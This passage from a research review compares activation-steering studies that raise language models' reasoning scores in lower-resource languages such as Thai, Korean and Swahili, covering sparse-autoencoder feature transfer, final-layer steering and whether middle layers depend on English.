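Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, steered with sparse-autoencoder features instead of whole language differences. They collected problems that a model solved in English but not in, say, Korean. From these they kept features that were at some point the most active one in the correct English reasoning but never in the failed Korean reasoning. They discarded the most frequent half of these features, because those mostly reflected general habits of writing, and also the rarest tenth. Let $d_f$ be the direction of feature $f$ and $\bar{z}_f$ its average activity in correct solutions. The vector they add at each generated token is

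$$\Delta h = \alpha \sum_{f \in C} \left(\bar{z}_f^{\,E} - \bar{z}_f^{\,T}\right) d_f$$

where $C$ is the set of selected features.

In Gemma-2-9B, steering at layer 20 raised MGSM scores from 78.4% to 82.4% in Thai, from 76.4% to 78.4% in Korean and from 75.6% to 79.2% in Swahili. Outputs stayed in the target language almost as consistently as before, so the gains don't come from switching to English. Of the 28 features selected for Korean, 25 were active in both English and Korean, often on matching words for ideas such as quantity or equality, but they were less active in Korean. This fits the idea that languages share a concept space, which the model activates less reliably in languages it handles less well.

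Two other results fit the staged account less well. First, steering improved MGSM scores over a broad range of layers, although layer 20 was best overall. Korean scores were above 78% with steering at layer 4, 12, 20 or 34 of 42, and slightly higher at layer 12 than at layer 20. Only steering at layer 38 did worse than no steering. Second, steering also worked with Spanish as the source instead of English. The average MGSM gain in Gemma was 2.4 points with Spanish and 3.2 with English, and in Qwen2.5-7B it was 2.8 points with Spanish and 2.1 with English.

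Controls on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, give only moderate support for the selected features. Gemma's average score over Thai, Korean and Vietnamese was 48.6% without steering, 51.1% with the selected features, 49.0% with random ones and 46.9% with the vector reversed. In Vietnamese, random features did slightly better than selected ones. Suppressing the selected features while the model worked in English lowered its average score from 56.9% to 52.1%, while suppressing random ones lowered it to 55.3%, so the selected features seem to matter for solving problems. However, Song and colleagues selected them using right and wrong answers from the benchmark itself, apparently without holding back any problems for testing, which may inflate the gains.

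### Gains from the last layer

Wang and Koehn (2026) also steered a model away from English in *Strengthening Target-Language Features*. For each language, they chose the three features whose activity differed most from the other languages' average. They added the corresponding vector at the last token of the prompt, in the final layer of Gemma-3-12B. Average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.8% on XCOPA (choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event), from 45.6% to 49.8% on XNLI, and from 54.8% to 62.6% on PAWS-X (deciding whether two sentences mean the same). On MGSM it rose only from 80.5% to 81.1%.

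An increase of 11 points from strengthening the target language looks like a serious problem for any account in which the model works in English. But at the final layer, the method can't change how the model processes a question. Only a rescaling and the output matrix remain. In XCOPA and PAWS-X, the model's answer is whichever of the letters A and B scores higher, so with $u_A$ and $u_B$ as their output vectors (including the fixed weights of the rescaling), the model picks A when

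$$(u_A - u_B)\cdot h \;>\; -\alpha\,(u_A - u_B)\cdot v$$

The right-hand side is the same for every question in a language, so steering only moves the threshold between A and B. This can help a lot if the model chooses one letter too often. Its unsteered scores were about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The argument also explains why multiplying the vector $h$ by a constant, one of the paper's controls, left accuracy almost unchanged.

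Mathematics scores improved little, probably because this steering affects only the first token of a long answer. On the XCOPA validation questions, steering worked about as well at layer 6 (a gain of 13.9 points) as at the final layer (13.4 points). The threshold argument doesn't strictly apply at layer 6, since 41 layers follow it, but a constant push there could also shift the model's preference for one letter. Counting how often the model chose each letter before and after steering would show whether this happened.

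Wang and Koehn also compared their method, which strengthens the target language, with a learned map that moves each vector towards English. The map did better on XCOPA and PAWS-X (67.5% on the latter) and worse on XNLI (45.8%). Unlike a constant vector, the map depends on the question, so its gains need not come from a shifted threshold.

### How much depends on depth and on English

The effect sizes are not directly comparable because the studies use different models, prompts and languages. MGSM is the closest thing to a common scale.

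| Study and model | Direction of steering | Unsteered | Steered | Evidence on layers | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | towards English, then back | 67.9% | 71.0% | best near layers 20 and 23 of 28 | reversed vector in early layers: 70.9% |
| Kirtane and Huang, Llama-3.1-8B | English examples towards the question's language | 61.0% | 65.9% | layer 5 of 32 chosen most often | random vectors: 62.4% |
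| Song and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | towards features stronger in English | 76.8% | 80.0% | gains across a broad range | Spanish as source: 79.2% |
| Wang and Koehn, Gemma-3-12B | towards the target language | 80.5% | 81.1% | final layer; layer 6 similar on XCOPA | rescaling on XCOPA: almost no change |
| Bandarkar and colleagues, three mixture-of-experts models | towards experts used for the task in English | varies | gain of 1–2% | only the middle layers help | experts for other languages: scores fall |

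In the models without experts, the gains don't depend on steering in the middle layers. Gains from steering early layers are only weak evidence against the importance of the middle, because a vector added at layer 4 can reach the middle layers too. Gains from late layers are stronger evidence. Korean scores in Gemma-2-9B improved with steering at layer 34, at a relative depth of 0.81, and the best layer for Li and colleagues was also well past the middle. Even so, the model may not be using those late layers to solve the problem. Steering at every generated token changes the text the model writes, and that text passes through all the layers again on the next step. Promoting an expert also affects later computation, because it changes the vectors that later layers and their routers receive. The stronger dependence on depth in the routing results therefore needs another explanation, perhaps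 the shortage of mathematics experts outside the middle layers.

Steering the middle layers towards English helps, but it isn't necessary. Spanish features worked about as well as English ones in one model and somewhat less well in another, and removing language-specific information helped without adding any English. Moving English examples towards the question's language brought one of the largest gains on MGSM. These results favour the view that well-learned languages share the middle layers over the view that those layers need English. Measuring how much of the benefit is specific to English would require steering one model towards English, Spanish and a random direction at every layer while keeping its written language fixed. No study here has done this.
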